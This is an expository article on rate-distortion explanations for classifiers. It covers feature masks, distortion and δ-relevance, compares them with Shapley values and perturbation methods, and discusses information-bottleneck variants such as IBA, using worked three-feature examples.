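# Rate-distortion explanations: small feature masks that preserve a classifier's decision, and what they guarantee

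## Explaining a decision by the features that suffice for it

A rate-distortion explanation accounts for a single decision of a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. It marks a small part of the input, such as a few hundred pixels of a photograph, such that the classifier's output hardly changes when random values replace the rest. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named the method in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. They wanted to explain the decisions of neural networks, which have so many parameters, combined so nonlinearly, that nobody can tell from the parameters why a network classified one image as a monkey and another as a dog.

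### Scores and masks

A classifier assigns each class a number, called the classifier score, that expresses how likely the input is to belong to that class and usually lies between 0 and 1. Explanations of single decisions commonly use only the score of the predicted class, as Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) point out in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, so one can treat the classifier as a function Φ that maps an input x to one number Φ(x). The features are the components of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a text or the entries in a patient's record.

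A mask is a vector with one entry per feature, 1 if the feature keeps its value and 0 if a random value replaces it. Offering a mask as an explanation for a photograph means claiming that the pixels it keeps, with their values in that photograph, are enough to keep the classifier's score roughly the same. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes finding a mask for one input from feature selection, which looks for variables that matter across all inputs. If a model predicts disease from patient records, the mask for one patient may keep age and the mask for another may keep blood pressure.

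Wäldchen and colleagues draw a tiny classifier, both as a logical circuit and as a neural network, that is small enough to work through by hand. It has three features, each 0 or 1:

$$\Phi(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1 \text{ and } x_2)\ \text{ or }\ (\text{not } x_3)$$

Suppose a classifier takes three binary features and outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 or if $x_3$ is 0. For the input (1, 1, 0), both conditions hold. If $x_3$ is fixed at 0, the output remains 1 whatever the other two features are, so a mask that keeps only $x_3$ is sufficient. If only $x_1$ is fixed and the other two are set by independent fair coin flips, the output is 1 with probability 3/4. If all three are set by coin flips, the probability is 5/8.

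### Sufficient sets, gradients and shares of credit

Most methods for explaining a classifier instead give every feature a relevance score. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts them roughly into those that use gradients, those that propagate activations through the network's neurons, those that fit a simpler surrogate model, and those that draw on game theory.

A gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, illustrate a limitation of this approach with a linear classifier, $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$. Its gradient is the weight vector $w$, which is the same for every image, so it cannot show which parts of a particular image mattered. Differentiating with respect to the mask instead gives $w_i x_i$ for each pixel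 $i$, which is large only where both the weight and the pixel value are large. The problem is less severe for neural networks, but Fong and Vedaldi still find gradient maps diffuse, with strong responses in regions that hold no obvious information. A related problem arises with the three-feature classifier, whose features can be flipped but not changed by tiny amounts. At (1, 1, 0), no single flip alters the output, so a method that varied one feature at a time would assign no importance to any of them.

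The game-theoretic methods avoid this by trying features in all combinations. They treat the features as players in a team and divide the team's result among them by the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Let $\nu(S)$ be the amount by which the average output rises when the features in $S$ stay fixed and the others vary at random, compared with letting all of them vary. With $d$ features, the share of feature $i$ is then

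$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S \text{ without } i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\bigr),$$

which is the gain from adding feature $i$, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble. At the input (1, 1, 0) this gives 1/12 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 5/24 to $x_3$. The shares add up to 3/8, the distance between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 5/8. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, applies this rule to machine-learning models. LIME, the best-known surrogate method, perturbs the input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple additive model to them, whose weights serve as the relevance scores.

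The Shapley value spreads credit over all three features of the example, while the smallest sufficient mask keeps only one. Both answers are correct, and both come from the same eight averages, one for each subset of features. In Wäldchen and colleagues' formulation, $\nu(S)$ directly determines whether the set $S$ preserves the output with a required probability. They aim to find small sets with a guaranteed value, whereas the Shapley value divides such a value among the features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reach a similar view in *Explaining by Removing*, a survey of 26 methods. They classify each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines and how it summarises the results. SHAP and the mask methods differ in the summary: SHAP reports Shapley values, while the mask methods report a subset of features with a high value.

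Anyone can test a sufficient mask by fixing the marked features, drawing the others at random and observing the score. A list of credits cannot be tested this directly, because a share of 1/12 does not determine what the classifier will do in any particular case. However, the mask does not show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ together would have produced the same output without $x_3$. A feature's absence from a sufficient mask therefore shows only that the decision could stand without it, not that the feature was irrelevant.

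### A sender, a receiver and an accepted error

The method takes its name from rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded and that underlies the lossy compression of sound and images. Sending a long message exactly can take many bits, so the sender and receiver accept some average error, called the distortion, in the rebuilt message. They then look for the smallest number of bits per symbol, called the rate, that keeps the error within the agreed limit. A larger rate allows a smaller distortion.

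The bits in question are bits of mutual information, the amount that knowing one random quantity tells, on average, about another. For a signal $X$ and its compressed version $\tilde X$ it is

$$I(X;\tilde X)=\sum_{x,\tilde x}p(x,\tilde x)\,\log_2\frac{p(\tilde x\,|\,x)}{p(\tilde x)}.$$

Suppose $X$ is the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information is 1 bit if $\tilde X$ is a perfect copy and 0 if it is an unrelated toss. If $\tilde X$ is a copy that is wrong 11% of the time, the formula gives $0.89\log_2(0.89/0.5)+0.11\log_2(0.11/0.5)$, or about 0.74 − 0.24 = 0.50 bits, half as much as for a perfect copy.

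Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, restate Shannon's result that the lowest achievable rate at distortion $D$ is the smallest mutual information $I(X;\tilde X)$ over all encodings with expected distortion at most $D$. A sender needs 1,000 bits to transmit a record of 1,000 coin tosses without error. If the receiver accepts 110 wrong tosses, about 500 bits are enough in principle, given a good code and a long enough record. A simpler method is to transmit some tosses exactly and let the receiver guess the rest. Half the guesses would be wrong, so the sender could omit at most 220 tosses and would still need 780 bits.

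A feature mask works in the same way as the naive scheme. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta illustrate the method with a story about Alice and Bob, who both have access to the same neural network. Alice has an image that the network classifies as "monkey", and she wants to convey this to Bob, who does not have the image. She may send him only a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the rest of the picture with random values and runs the network on the result. Alice does best to send the pixels that were most relevant to the prediction "monkey", and those pixels are the explanation. The rate is the number of pixels she sends, and the distortion is how far, on average, the network's score for Bob's picture is from its score for the original.

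The transmission succeeds if the classifier's score for Bob's picture is close to its score for the original, even if the picture looks like static with a few patches of fur. The distortion therefore measures the difference between two classifier outputs, whereas in ordinary image compression it measures the difference between two images. The best pixels to send can also depend on the reference distribution, the distribution from which Bob draws his random values.

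Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed the vocabulary of rate-distortion theory. In their paper, the relevant features correspond to the compressed description, and the expected deviation of the score corresponds to the reconstruction error. They measure the rate in features rather than bits, which understates what a real transmission would need. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel in the set adds 1 to the rate, but sending it would take about 16 bits for its position and another 24 for its colour at the usual precision. The trade-off between the size of a description and the error it leaves carries over to masks. Shannon's theorems about the best possible code do not, because his sender may use any code, while Alice can only pass on features or withhold them.

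There is a second and closer link to information theory. Tishby and colleagues objected that rate-distortion theory needs a distortion function before it can begin, and that choosing one arbitrarily means deciding arbitrarily which features of the signal count. A transcript, for example, is a tiny fraction of a speech recording and loses nothing that matters for recognising words, but it is useless for identifying the speaker. Their remedy, the information bottleneck, is to name a second variable $Y$ that one wants to predict, and to look for the compressed version $\tilde X$ that keeps as few bits as possible about $X$ for the bits it keeps about $Y$, by minimising

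$$I(\tilde X;X)-\beta\, I(\tilde X;Y),$$

where the number $\beta$ sets how much a bit about $Y$ is worth. Other researchers have built explanation methods on this formula, and in those the size of an explanation really is a quantity of information.

### Where the method came from

The idea that part of an input can settle a decision is much older than neural networks. In logic, a prime implicant is a set of features that preserves the output for every possible value of the others, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing this property. For the three-feature classifier at (1, 1, 0), both {$x_3$} and {$x_1$, $x_2$} are prime implicants, so a prime implicant need not be the smallest set that preserves the output. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) connects the explanation of classifiers to "probabilistic prime implicants", which must preserve the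 output for most values of the other features instead of all of them. Wäldchen and colleagues had already quantified "most" by calling a set δ-relevant if fixing it preserves the output with probability at least δ. In the example, {$x_1$} is δ-relevant at δ = 3/4, although fixing it does not guarantee the output.

Computer vision researchers reached a similar idea by experiment. Fong and Vedaldi used optimisation to find a mask for a trained classifier's input image, with entries between 0 and 1, and replaced the masked-out regions with a blur, a constant colour or noise. They described a "deletion game", which finds the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, and a "preservation game", which finds the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses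 the same two definitions and describes the preserved region as minimal sufficient evidence.

The two games can have different answers. At (1, 1, 0), keeping $x_3$ is enough to preserve the output, but deleting $x_3$ alone does not destroy it, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ still preserve it. Destroying the output requires deleting $x_3$ and one of the others. A deletion experiment therefore shows that the classifier fails without some part of the input, but not whether that part alone would be enough. Fong and Vedaldi nevertheless use the term "minimally sufficient" for the parts that deletion singled out, such as the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck. Rate-distortion explanations are a form of the preservation game, which tests whether a part is enough on its own.

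A practical drawback of both games is that the result depends on a weight that balances the size of the mask against the score. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes this weight by fixing the area of the mask in advance and finding the mask of that area with the highest score. The procedure then searches for the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen level.

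A third line of work produced rules instead of pictures. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defines an "anchor" as a set of conditions that the input meets, for example that a person's education ended at high school or earlier. The precision of an anchor is the share of other inputs meeting the same conditions that receive the same prediction, and the best anchor is the shortest one whose precision is high enough. Without the length requirement the problem would be trivial, because a rule that fits only the input at hand is perfectly precise but useless. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed an efficient algorithm for finding such rules and tested them with users. Users who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than users who saw linear explanations or none. This is encouraging for sufficient conditions in general, but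 it may not extend to masks, because a short rule in words is easier to apply to a new case than a scatter of pixels.

Neither masks nor sufficient conditions were new by 2019, when Macdonald, Wäldchen, Hauch and Kutyniok published their framework, and their abstract presents the work as a formalisation of a widespread idea. They complained that researchers had mostly judged explanations by whether the highlighted features agreed with human intuition, and that no one had formally defined what makes a feature relevant to a decision. Their definition uses the average change in the score over random replacements. They used it to prove how hard it is to find the smallest relevant set, then proposed an approximate method for deep networks called Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE).

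## The objective: few features, little change in the output

Saying that a few features are enough for a decision requires stating where the other features get their values and how much the output may change. Macdonald and colleagues specify both in a short definition for an input x with d features and a classifier Φ whose score lies between 0 and 1.

### Distortion and rate

Let S be the set of kept features. The obfuscation of x is a random input y that agrees with x on S and takes its remaining values from a random draw n out of the reference distribution. So $y_i=x_i$ for every feature i in S, and $y_i=n_i$ for all others. The distortion of S is half the average squared change in the score:

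$$D(S)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The distortion squares the change in the score, so a single fall of 0.4 counts as much as sixteen falls of 0.1. The factor ½ is a convention, and Macdonald and colleagues drop it in their later paper on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. This doubles every distortion but doesn't change the ranking of masks.

The same quantity splits into two parts:

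$$D(S)=\tfrac12\bigl(\Phi(x)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(y)]\bigr)^2+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}[\Phi(y)].$$

The first part grows as the average score moves away from the original score, and the second grows as the scores of individual obfuscations spread out. If the original score is 0.7 and the obfuscations score 0.5 and 0.9 equally often, the average is still 0.7, but the distortion is 0.02. Some definitions ignore this spread. For example, the "sufficient explanations" of Khosravi and co-authors, discussed in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021), require only that the average score stay on the same side of the decision threshold.

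The rate-distortion function gives the size of the smallest set that keeps the distortion within a limit ε:

$$R(\epsilon)=\min\{|S| : D(S)\le\epsilon\}.$$

Keeping all d features always gives a distortion of zero, so the full set meets every limit. Loosening the limit never raises R(ε). The explanation is a smallest set that meets the limit, and there may be several.

### Distortion as the chance of a changed decision

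For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, the distortion has a simpler meaning. The squared difference between Φ(x) and Φ(y) is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it survives. Its average is therefore the probability of a change. If p(S) stands for the probability that the decision survives when S is fixed, then

$$D(S)=\tfrac12\,\bigl(1-p(S)\bigr).$$

A set is δ-relevant if p(S) is at least δ. By the formula, this holds exactly when D(S) is at most (1 − δ)/2, so the smallest δ-relevant set has R((1 − δ)/2) features. For example, requiring the decision to survive in 90% of cases means setting ε to 0.05. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, point out that p(S) is also called precision, as in the anchors method.

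With graded scores, distortion is less closely tied to whether the decision changes. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the score moves by t or more is at most 2D(S)/t². Suppose a two-class classifier gives the predicted class a score of 0.9, and a mask has distortion 0.01. The decision changes only if the score falls by about 0.4, which has a probability of at most 12.5%. A small distortion can therefore still allow the decision to change in one case out of eight.

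At δ = 1, the kept features must preserve the decision for every possible value of the others. Wäldchen and colleagues consider this too strict for images, because an attacker can often change a classifier's prediction by manipulating one small region, regardless of where the object is. A mask that rules this out has to cover much of the picture. A slightly lower δ allows some failures and can shorten the explanation, even in small problems. Izza and colleagues describe a decision tree with three features in which two of them guarantee the prediction, and one of those two alone preserves it in 15 of 16 cases. That feature is enough at δ = 0.93 but not at δ = 0.94. Wäldchen and colleagues warn that a slight change in δ can even produce a solution that shares no feature with the previous one.

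### A worked example

The three-feature classifier from the previous section, $\Phi=(x_1 \text{ and } x_2)$ or $(\text{not } x_3)$, has a different explanation at a different input. At (1, 1, 1) the output is again 1, but only because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, since $x_3=1$ makes $(\text{not } x_3)$ false. Let the reference distribution set each replaced feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others.

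The probability is 5/8 with nothing fixed and 3/4 with only $x_1$ fixed, the same as at (1, 1, 0). The change comes from $x_3$, because fixing it at 1 leaves "$x_1$ and $x_2$", which holds in one case out of four. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table.

| Kept features S | Probability p(S) that the decision survives | Distortion D(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 3/16 |
| {1} or {2} | 3/4 | 1/8 |
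| {3} | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 |

The rate-distortion function is a staircase with three levels:

$$R(\epsilon)=\begin{cases}2 & \text{if } 0\le\epsilon<1/8,\\ 1 & \text{if } 1/8\le\epsilon<3/16,\\ 0 & \text{if } \epsilon\ge 3/16.\end{cases}$$

At the middle level {1} and {2} do equally well, so the smallest mask is not unique. Wäldchen and colleagues expect this wherever an input contains redundant information. Their example is a classifier that detects three consecutive zeros in a string of eight bits. The string 01000010 has four zeros in a row, and either the first three or the last three of them are enough to determine the classifier's decision. They claim only that a good explanation should contain such a set, not that the set is a full explanation for a human reader.

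### Judging δ against the base rate

The first row of the table shows that a mask that keeps no features preserves the decision in five cases out of eight, because that is how often this classifier outputs 1 on a random input. For any δ up to 5/8, the smallest δ-relevant set is therefore empty and explains nothing.

The size of a mask depends partly on how often the classifier outputs the same class for random inputs. At the input (1, 0, 1) the classifier outputs 0, which it does for only three of the eight possible inputs. With δ = 0.6, the decision at (1, 1, 1) needs no features, while the decision at (1, 0, 1) needs one, $x_3$, which preserves it with probability 3/4. The first mask is smaller only because random inputs favour class 1, so its size does not show that the first decision is simpler. Similarly, if an image classifier assigned most noise images to one class, photographs of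 that class would receive very small masks.

For this reason, a value of δ means little without p(∅), the survival probability of the empty mask. The quantity ν(S) behind the Shapley value already subtracts p(∅), so for the set {1} it is 3/4 − 5/8 = 1/8, out of a possible 3/8. "Keeping $x_1$ preserves the decision 75% of the time" sounds far more impressive than "keeping $x_1$ closes a third of the gap to certainty", though both describe the same mask. For graded scores, D(∅) can serve as the baseline.

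### When one more feature makes things worse

A larger set of kept features can preserve the decision less well than a smaller one. In the table, fixing $x_3$ alone lowers the survival probability from 5/8 to 1/4 and doubles the distortion, and adding it to {1} lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2. This happens because $x_3$ takes the favourable value 0 half the time when it varies at random, but never when it is fixed at 1.

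Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat and a dog. If a mask for the prediction "cat" already covers the cat, extending it to the dog makes it less sufficient. The smallest mask therefore tends to leave out the dog, and random values replace it. A reader who sees only the mask does not learn that the classifier chose "cat" despite contrary evidence.

This cannot happen at δ = 1, because if the output stays the same for every completion of the kept features, it also stays the same for the completions that agree with the input on one more feature. Below δ = 1 there is no such guarantee, and three notions of "minimal" differ. A set that passes the threshold is locally minimal if dropping any single feature makes it fail, subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it passes, and smallest if no set with fewer features passes. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023)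 studies locally minimal sets, the weakest of the three notions, because they are easier to compute, and notes that they need not be subset-minimal.

To find a locally minimal set, Izza and colleagues give a procedure that starts with all features and goes through them once, dropping each one whose removal leaves a set that still passes. This does not guarantee local minimality. Applied to the table with δ = 0.6, in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, the procedure keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ because {2, 3} and {1, 3} both fail at 1/2. It then drops $x_3$ and returns {1, 2}, although {2} alone would pass, and so would the empty set. Going through the features a second time fixes the error in this example.

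Repeatedly removing single features does not always find the smallest set that preserves the decision. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 when exactly one of its three features is 0, and 1 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), the full set preserves the decision with certainty, any one or two features preserve it with probability 1/2, and the empty set preserves it with probability 5/8. If the required probability is δ = 0.6, a search that removes one feature at a time stops at the full set, even though the empty set meets the requirement.

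Building a set up from empty can also fail. If the classifier checks whether $x_1$ equals $x_2$, then at (1, 1) neither feature alone raises the survival probability above the base rate of 1/2, but the two together raise it to 1. A search that adds one feature at a time, and only if that feature raises the probability, will therefore add none.

Izza and colleagues report that the locally minimal sets they computed were, with rare exceptions, subset-minimal. Their experiments cover decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and graph-based classifiers. The same may not hold for neural networks on images, because a picture can easily contain evidence for several classes.

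Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that removing one feature at a time can miss a subset-minimal set for a single input, even if each step removes the feature whose loss lowers the survival probability least. If the survival probability is instead averaged over all inputs, keeping another feature never lowers it, and the same procedure always ends at a subset-minimal set. In the example, fixing $x_3$ raises the average over all eight inputs from 17/32 to 13/16, more than fixing any other single feature does, because $x_3$ often settles the output one way or the other. At (1, 1, 1), however, fixing $x_3$ lowers the survival probability. The averaged version therefore identifies the features the classifier generally depends on, and it cannot replace a mask for one decision.

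### Three ways to pose the trade-off

So far the user has set the accepted distortion and asked for the smallest set. One can also fix the number of features at k and look for the set of at most that size with the least distortion, or minimise a weighted sum of the two:

$$\min_{S}\; D(S)+\lambda\,|S|.$$

All three describe the same trade-off but differ in what the user sets. If the user limits the distortion, the size of the mask is a finding. When one decision needs 50 pixels and another needs 5,000 at the same ε, the difference reflects something about the classifier, provided the base rates are similar. If the user fixes the size instead, the finding is the distortion that remains, and publishing the mask without its distortion omits that finding.

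*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) and *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) both define the explanation by a fixed size. Macdonald and colleagues give a practical reason in the Frank-Wolfe paper. When mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, the masks within a size limit form a convex region, which is easy to optimise over, whereas those within a distortion limit generally do not. They add that a mask that is optimal at one size may do badly at others. One can still recover R(ε) by running the optimisation for several values of k, much as the extremal-perturbation method searches over mask areas.

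The original method uses the weighted sum, which fixes neither the size nor the distortion. The weight λ is how much a feature must reduce the distortion to be worth including, and few users will know in advance what value they want. Macdonald and colleagues chose 0.5 for images of handwritten digits and 0.05 for colour photographs, after searching on one image from each data set. It is hard to know whether a value tuned on a single image suits the rest.

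The weighted sum can also miss masks that both other forms of the problem produce, as the table shows. The sum is 3/16 for the empty set, 1/8 + λ for the best single feature, and 2λ for the pair {1, 2}. A single feature gives a lower sum than the empty set only if λ is below 1/16, and a lower sum than the pair only if λ is above 1/8. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the one-feature masks {1} and {2} never appear, and the solution jumps from no features to two as λ falls below 3/32. In Shannon's theory, the rate-distortion curve is convex, so a weighted sum can reach every part of it. The curve for masks may not be convex, and the weighted sum then skips the points where the curve bulges outwards.

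### Which output to preserve

A mask can only preserve the output that the distortion measures, and a classifier has several outputs that could be measured. Most networks first compute an unbounded score for each class, then convert these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. In their experiments, Macdonald and colleagues explain the predicted class's score before the softmax, although their definition assumes scores between 0 and 1. On an unbounded scale the distortion has no natural maximum, so the same ε or λ can be strict for one network and lax for another.

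Whether a mask passes can depend on whether distortion is measured on the scores before the softmax or on the probabilities. Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3, which makes the probability of "cat" 0.88. If an obfuscation raises both scores by 3, the probability stays the same, but the squared change in the "cat" score is 9. Kolek and colleagues point out that only the measure based on probabilities is unaffected when all scores shift by the same amount. Missing a changed decision is a more serious error. If an obfuscation leaves "cat" at 5 and raises "dog" to 7, the score-based distortion is zero, but the probability of "cat" drops to 0.12 and the network predicts "dog".

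Probabilities avoid this error but barely reflect changes in a very confident prediction. With two classes, a lead of 10 points already gives a probability above 0.9999, so an obfuscation that cuts the lead from 20 points to 10 lowers the probability by less than 0.0001. A mask may therefore preserve the probability but lose much of the evidence for the decision.

Another option is to ignore the scores and count only whether the predicted class stays the same, as δ-relevance does. *Zorro* (2021) does this for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Its masks select nodes and node features, and its measure is the expected agreement with the model's prediction on the complete input. Agreement is easy to interpret, but it counts a class score of 0.51 as a full success. It also changes in jumps, so it is awkward for gradient-based methods.

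*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* allows any measure of distance between outputs, including one over the scores of all classes, which is stricter than one over a single class. Suppose the network gives a photograph 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "wolf", and an obfuscation changes this to 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The distance for "dog" alone is zero, while the Euclidean distance over all classes is about 0.42. Under the stricter measure, the mask also has to preserve the score for "wolf", which may take more features. Kolek and colleagues extend the idea to models that predict quantities instead of classes. For a model that predicts radio signals across a city, they compute the distortion only on selected parts of the output, so the mask explains the prediction there and the rest of the map may change.

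## Measuring the explanation in bits: information bottleneck versions

So far the size of an explanation has been the number of features it keeps, but two masks that keep the same number can carry very different amounts of information. If every photograph in a data set has a black pixel in the top left corner, keeping that pixel adds 1 to the rate, even though Bob could have filled it in himself. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, keeping both adds 2, although the second adds no information. Several researchers have therefore replaced the count with mutual information, measured in bits, mostly by adapting the information bottleneck.

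### Why a single input has no mutual information

Mutual information is an average over random quantities, whereas an explanation concerns one input. Once the input and the mask are fixed, the kept features are constants, so the ratio inside the formula's logarithm is 1 and the mutual information is 0 bits for every mask. It can be nonzero only if something varies. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, vary the input and consider how much information the kept features carry about the output across a data set. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, mix noise into the network and estimate how much of the signal gets through.

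The previous section showed, for the three-feature classifier, that an average over inputs can favour a feature that explains a particular decision badly. This also happens when the explanation is measured in bits. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the output has an entropy of 0.95 bits, the average number needed to report it. Feature $x_3$ supplies 0.55 of these bits and $x_1$ only 0.05, although $x_3$ is the worst single feature to keep at (1, 1, 1).

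For continuous features, noise is needed even when the input varies. A real number has unlimited decimal places, so a network that passes on an activation unchanged can transmit infinitely many bits. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, therefore lists the degeneracy of bottleneck quantities in deterministic models as an obstacle to applying information theory to trained networks.

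### From a limit on distortion to a limit on information

Distortion and bits are directly linked if the distortion is log-loss. Let $Y$ be the output that Bob has to predict, and $T$ the message that Alice computes from the input $X$, possibly with added noise. Bob assigns every class $y$ a probability $q(y)$ and then pays $-\log_2 q(y)$ for the class that turns out to be the output. He pays 1 bit if he gave that class a probability of 1/2, 0.15 bits if he gave it 0.9, and infinitely many if he gave it 0. After a message $t$, his expected loss is

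$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(Y)\,|\,t\bigr]=H(Y\,|\,t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\,|\,t)\,\|\,q\bigr).$$

The first term is the entropy of the output once the message is known. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log_2(p/q)$ under the true probabilities $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. Bob therefore does best to report the true probabilities given the message, and Nikolaou gives his average loss as the conditional entropy $H(Y|T)$. With the whole input in hand he would lose $H(Y|X)$. The distortion is what he loses by receiving only the message:

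$$H(Y|T)-H(Y|X)=I(X;Y)-I(T;Y).$$

Keeping the distortion at most ε thus means requiring $I(T;Y)\ge I(X;Y)-\epsilon$. The rate is the smallest $I(T;X)$ for any message $T$ that meets this requirement. Replacing the requirement with a weighted term gives the objective $I(T;X)-\beta I(T;Y)$, the information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues.

Nikolaou gives an example in which accepting a small distortion halves the message. The input has 19 bits, of which 16 are irrelevant and three encode a number from 0 to 7. The label indicates whether the number is at least 4, but it is wrong with probability 0.2 for even numbers and 0.1 for odd ones. Two bits are enough to predict the label as well as possible, one for whether the number is at least 4 and one for whether it is even. If Alice sends only the first of these bits, Bob's average loss rises from 0.595 to 0.610 bits, a distortion of 0.015 bits.

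Even when the average loss is within a limit, the explanation of a single decision can be poor. Suppose Alice always sends $x_3$ from the three-feature classifier. Bob then loses 0.41 bits on average, but at (1, 1, 1) he loses 2 bits, because he gives the actual output a probability of only 1/4.

### Adding noise inside the network

Schulz and colleagues call their method Information Bottleneck Attribution, or IBA. They take a trained image classifier, leave its weights unchanged and choose a layer in the middle of the network. For every activation $R$ in this layer they estimate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over many images. Then they replace the activation with

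$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2).$$

Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only Gaussian noise with a typical mean and spread. Together the λs form a relaxed mask over hidden activations, with this noise as the reference distribution.

The mutual information between $R$ and $Z$ is the average divergence of $P(Z|R)$, the distribution of $Z$ for a given activation, from $P(Z)$, its distribution over all images. Computing $P(Z)$ would require an integral over all possible feature maps. Schulz and colleagues therefore use a variational approximation, following *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). They replace $P(Z)$ with a simple distribution $Q(Z)$, in which every activation is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ and independent of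 the others. The error always has the same sign:

$$I(R;Z)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z|R)\,\|\,Q(Z))\bigr]}_{\mathcal{L}_I}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\bigr)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_I.$$

The mask then minimises $\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\beta\mathcal{L}_I$, where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the network's log-loss on the target class. Because β multiplies the information about the input, a larger β lets fewer bits through, which is the opposite of its effect in Tishby and colleagues' formula.

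Both distributions in $\mathcal{L}_I$ are normal, so the cost of one activation has an exact formula. If the activation lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, the cost is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2r^2-1-2\ln(1-\lambda)\bigr]\ \text{nats},$$

where one nat is 1.44 bits.

| λ | Cost in bits at r = 0 | Cost in bits at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
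| 0.99 | 5.92 | 8.75 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

An activation exactly at its mean still counts for more than zero bits, because the reduced noise reveals to the next layer that the value is close to the mean. At the same λ, an unusual activation counts for more bits than a typical one, so a bright spot on the heatmap partly reflects how unusual the activation is.

The last row shows the main difference from counting features. A feature that passes unchanged adds 1 to a count but infinitely many bits to the bottleneck measure, because each tenfold reduction of the remaining noise adds about 3.3 bits. A mask of zeros and ones would therefore total either zero bits or infinitely many, and only intermediate values of λ can give a finite trade-off.

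How loose the bound is depends on the distribution of the activations. For a single normally distributed activation at λ = 0.5, the mutual information is 0.50 bits and the bound is 0.64 bits. If two activations always have the same value, the bound counts both as if they were independent. The bound holds only for the average over images, and the value for one image is a single term in that average.

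To make a heatmap, Schulz and colleagues start with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, so that nearly all the information passes. They take ten gradient steps, each on ten copies of the image with different noise, so one heatmap requires 100 evaluations of the network. They blur the mask during optimisation to prevent a grid pattern. They then add up the bits at each location and enlarge the map to the size of the image. In a faster variant, a second network learns to predict λ for any image.

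Schulz and colleagues compared the method with ten others on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The largest difference was in a test that measures the share of the highest-scored pixels lying inside a box that people had drawn around the object. For ResNet-50, the share was 62%, compared with 47% for the best earlier method and 17% for random scores. However, this test measures agreement with a human view of where the evidence should be. Schulz and colleagues argue that a heatmap highlighting the tracks instead of the locomotive may correctly show what the network uses.

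In a second test, Schulz and colleagues replaced parts of the image with a constant, once starting from the most relevant part and once from the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two score curves. On ResNet-50, the gap with small tiles was 0.572 for IBA and 0.565 for the best competitor. With larger tiles, it was 0.571 for IBA and 0.577 for the best competitor. They had tuned IBA's settings on this measure but used the other methods' original settings, so these scores are weak evidence that IBA is better.

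### Are regions with zero bits unnecessary?

Schulz and colleagues claim that areas scored near zero are guaranteed to be unnecessary for the network's decision. They reason that the method computes an upper bound on the information passed, so a bound of zero means that no information passed, and the network still predicted the class. The formula supports the first step, since the bound for an activation is zero only at λ = 0, where noise replaces the activation entirely.

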